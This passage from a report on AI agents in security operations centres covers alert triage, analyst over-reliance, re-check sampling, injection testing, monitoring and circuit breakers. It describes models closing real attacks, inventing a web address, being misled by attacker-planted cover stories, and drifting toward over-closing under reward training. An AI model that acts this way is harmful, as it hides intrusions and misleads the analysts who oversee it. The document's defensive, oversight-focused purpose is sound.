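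In Bono's figures, analysts who saw a wrong "benign" verdict still caught 54% of the emails it would have hidden, and analysts who didn't see the verdict caught 83%. Automatic closing would catch none. Reviewing a few closed items without showing the verdict should therefore find more mistakes than asking people to confirm every one. Bono instead concludes that the agent should close "benign" emails itself, because analysts usually agree with those verdicts and so gain little from reviewing them.

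Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study in which people using a model did better on routine security tasks but sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on harder ones. In a case study in *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), analysts at first verified everything an assistant suggested, then intervened only when they thought it necessary. This is efficient while the assistant performs well, but if an attack begins after analysts have come to trust the assistant, they will be checking fewer of its suggestions.

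A high volume of alerts makes this worse. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that analysts who face a steady stream of false alarms start to skim by severity and rely too heavily on the scores their tools assign. In a 2026 SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) lists confident but wrong output as one of these shortcomings.

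In the university SOC, analysts tended to either keep the assistant's draft report almost unchanged or rewrite it from scratch. They sent the assistant a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. On 26 tickets they deleted its statement of uncertainty before filing the report, so a later reader wouldn't have known about the doubt. Local knowledge justified some of those deletions. For example, the assistant couldn't decide about alerts for a tunnelling service, but the analysts knew that students often used it. The analysts also caught a web address the assistant had invented, but only because one of them asked where it came from.

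An approver who sees only a summary is unlikely to notice such a fabrication, or a planted explanation as plausible as AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses. Approval works as a check only if the approver can quickly compare the claim with the original record.

### Which decisions need a person?

People's attention is limited, so a SOC should reserve it for actions that are hard to undo and for dismissals that depend on an outsider's text. Bilal and colleagues recommend that each level of autonomy also have its own required evidence and its own way to undo a change. The online shop could divide its decisions like this:

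| Decision | Who makes it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs within the agent's permissions | Agent | Limits on queries, and a log of each one |
| Raise an alert's priority | Agent | An analyst sees the alert |
| Block an outside address for an hour | Agent | Policy check, protected addresses and automatic expiry |
| Close an alert that trusted facts explain | Fixed rule | Random re-checks |
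| Close an alert because of the model's reading | Analyst | The original record beside each claim |
| Disable an account, isolate a server or change DNS | Analyst | Evidence and a tested way to undo the action |

A SOC with too many alerts may have to let the agent close some low-severity ones, and should then re-check more of the alerts the agent closes. The SOC can also hand control to a person when the agent's ordinary actions accumulate, as Agent-Lock does after a burst of medium-risk actions.

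### What should the analyst see?

Analysts hardly used the university assistant when it reported its search results as text, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. Banstola and colleagues then had ordinary software take a screenshot of each source the assistant consulted. The analysts had used the assistant on three tickets in the four weeks before this change, and in the last four weeks of the study they used it on 47.9% of all tickets. Other changes may have contributed, but the analysts' explanation is convincing. A model can make up text about a lookup, but it didn't control the software that took the screenshots.

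This fits earlier research on automation. According to the summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task.

A screenshot proves that a record exists but not that its contents are true. A genuine screenshot of the shop's firewall log would include the stranger's false claim that the test was approved. The display therefore has to show who wrote each piece of evidence, for example when the model gives three reasons for calling the blocked request harmless.

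| The model's claim | The record behind it | What the display marks |
|---|---|---|
| The firewall blocked the request | Action: Block | Provider-derived |
| The request was an approved test | A sentence in the User-Agent header | Written by the sender; no such test in the shop's schedule |
| Nobody signed in from this address afterwards | A search of the sign-in log that returned nothing | The search ended at 14:05 |

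The analyst can now see that the second claim comes from the suspect. The third is worthless because the sign-in to the staff account came at 14:09. All three might have appeared equally reliable in the model's own summary.

Ordinary code should build this display from the record IDs and search logs, and show outsiders' words as plain text. The code can also reject any "benign" verdict that cites no record. But a valid citation doesn't make a verdict correct. In Canale's tests, the models never cited an event that was missing from their evidence, but they still dismissed many real attacks.

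For the most serious actions, the display can hide the model's recommendation until the analyst has made a decision. *Trusting the Tool* notes that deciding first also reduces over-reliance. This step takes too long to use for every alert, but it suits an action such as isolating the payments server.

### Why closing needs more evidence than escalating

If an analyst investigates a harmless alert, the SOC loses some time. If the model closes a real attack, the investigation ends. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, express this difference as a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *C*_miss the cost of missing an attack and *C*_false the cost of investigating a false alarm. Closing the alert has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_miss, and escalating it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*_false. The two are equal when

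*p* = *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss).

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the model should escalate an alert when the probability of an attack is above 1/11, or about 9%. It should therefore escalate even an alert it is 90% sure is harmless. If a missed attack is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1%.

The formula needs an accurate probability, but a model's stated confidence may be inaccurate. Canale fine-tuned a small model for triage, and it gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer. Its training also favored closing too much, because closing had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%, more than four times the 9% threshold.

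Dismissing an alert is more dangerous than escalating it, but the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested made about as many searches before dismissing as before escalating. Four of the five designs retrieved fewer records before dismissing. When the searches for an attack alert found nothing, most of the designs dismissed it at least 88% of the time, even though an empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong table or the wrong hour.

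Asking the agent to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one agent must commit to a proposed decision, another challenges it in a separate context, and a third judges both positions against the evidence. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and can order more searches. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, slightly more than the 18.0% of all alerts that were part of the attack.

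The test was easier than it looks from these figures, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules that had no harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules, without any model, would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. A SOC couldn't have known this in advance, but AIDA's results could be quite different on more varied attacks. The failures of the other five designs are more informative, because they missed so many attacks even though the pattern was so regular.

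Fixed rules can also limit which alerts the model may close, which reduces the danger of it hiding an attack but doesn't remove it. In Canale's recommended system, alerts with a high risk score go straight to analysts, and the model can close the others only when its confidence is high. In three simulated two-day periods, earlier stages detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's answer. Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25 and helped cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, it hid four attacks.

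### How many closed alerts should people re-check?

Suppose a SOC's agent closes 80 alerts a day, and 1% of those closures are wrong. Over 30 days it closes 2,400 alerts, 24 of them wrongly. Each day, software picks four of the 80 at random and sends them to an analyst for a fresh investigation. At 45 minutes each, the four investigations take three hours a day, compared with 60 hours for all 80.

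Each wrong closure has a 5% chance of selection, so the chance that the month's sample includes at least one of the 24 is 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%. The analyst also has to recognise the mistake. If analysts miss attacks as often as Bono's control group did (17%), the chance of finding at least one falls to about 64%. If they see the agent's verdict first and miss 46%, it falls to about 48%. These miss rates come from phishing emails and may not hold for cloud alerts, but hiding the verdict adds no work.

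A month in which 120 re-checks find no mistakes is weaker evidence than it seems. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean roughly 70 wrong closures. If an intrusion raised just one alert and the agent closed it, the sample had a 95% chance of missing it. Random re-checks are therefore a good way to measure how often the agent errs but a poor way to catch a particular intruder.

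The SOC can re-check a larger share of the closures that relied on client-supplied text. Suppose eight of the day's 80 closures did. Re-checking four of those and two of the other 72 would take four and a half hours and raise the chance of reviewing a closure based on a planted cover story from 5% to 50%. Code has to select the alerts by the origin of the cited fields, because a misled model's explanation might omit the text that misled it. The SOC still needs the random part of the sample to find mistakes that nobody anticipated.

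Independent detection rules give another chance to catch an intruder. The shop could have a rule that raises an alert when an address blocked by the firewall later signs in to a staff account. The rule would use only provider-derived fields, and the agent would have no permission to close its alerts. A planted explanation might persuade the agent to dismiss the first alert, but it couldn't suppress this one. In the three simulations where Gemini 4 hid no attacks, it closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but every affected attack had another alert that stayed open.

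Detection rules also help the model. In ExCyTIn-Bench, GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.260 to 0.213 when Wu and colleagues removed the detection tools' alerts and left only the raw logs. But rules mostly catch the attacks their writers expected. Canale's system detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on and 17% of the others.

When a re-check finds a wrong closure, the SOC should search for other closures with the same account, address or wording, because an attacker whose cover story worked will probably reuse it.

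### Testing before and after deployment

A SOC needs to run its own tests, because neither published success rates nor a simulator can replace them. The simulator's predictions for GPT-4o mini were poor. The SOC can plant harmless false claims in each client-supplied field and run each of the assistant's tasks on the resulting records. It should send these records through the real firewall and SIEM instead of pasting them into a prompt.

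Six fields, three tasks (label, summary and recommendation) and two kinds of text (an instruction and a false explanation) make 36 combinations. Testing each one 20 times would take 720 runs. The shop also needs control runs on the same attack records without planted text, and runs on harmless records to count false alarms. A combination that never fails in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 17%, so the most exposed fields should get more runs.

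Test results apply only to the version tested. When Canale retrained the small triage model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, the share of alerts about unfamiliar attack types that it wrongly closed rose from 36% to between 43% and 86% across six training runs. More training on labelled examples, by contrast, lowered that share to 13%. A SOC that tested only familiar attacks could miss such a change, so its tests should include some attack types that were not used to tune the system.

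Teams have reason to repeat the tests when the incoming data, the search index or the configuration changes, as well as when the model does, because Zhang and colleagues warn that behaviour can drift in all these cases. In the university SOC, 55 of the 108 tickets ran under prompts that analysts had written themselves, so testing only the default prompt would have missed about half of the tickets.

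### Watching the agent and stopping it

Rittenhouse and Johnson advise keeping every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision. Live checks can use the same data. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking tool results for unexpected fields, oversized text or commands. Normal logs contain some of these too, so a match is a reason to look more closely at the agent's next steps but doesn't prove an attack.

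A SOC also needs to know how the agent normally behaves. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules, starting with the riskiest agents. Rules made for people work poorly for agents. Coding agents, for instance, open network tunnels and read stored credentials as part of legitimate work. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) describes about 73,000 alerts set off by AI tools and agents, of which 94.1% were noise and 0.02% were real attacks.

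A useful baseline for a triage agent would include the number of queries it makes per alert, the share of alerts it closes, the number of records it retrieves before closing one and the requests that its permissions block. A sudden rise in alerts closed after retrieving few records might mean that an attacker's cover story fooled the agent or that a model update made it worse. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends baselines that adapt as agents change. Adaptive baselines also need some fixed limits, because an attacker who changed the agent's behaviour slowly could otherwise make the new behaviour look normal. The agent also needs strict limits during the first month, when there is no baseline.

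If the agent crosses a serious threshold, software should suspend it without waiting for a person. Rittenhouse and Johnson call this a circuit breaker, and recommend four kinds of containment at once:

- revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its sessions;
- block its outgoing connections;
- disable its tools and preserve its current state for investigators;
- restrict access to data and record more detail.

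The shop should prepare these steps in advance and rehearse them with an account that the agent can't control. If the shop only stopped issuing new credentials, the agent could keep using its existing ones until they expired. An attacker might also trip the circuit breaker on purpose to stop triage during an intrusion, so while the agent is suspended, alerts must go to the human queue and the independent rules must keep running.

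Before restarting the agent, the shop should repeat its tests and find out when the abnormal behaviour began. It should then reopen the alerts closed on the agent's advice since that time, starting with those where the advice relied on text from outside the organisation.
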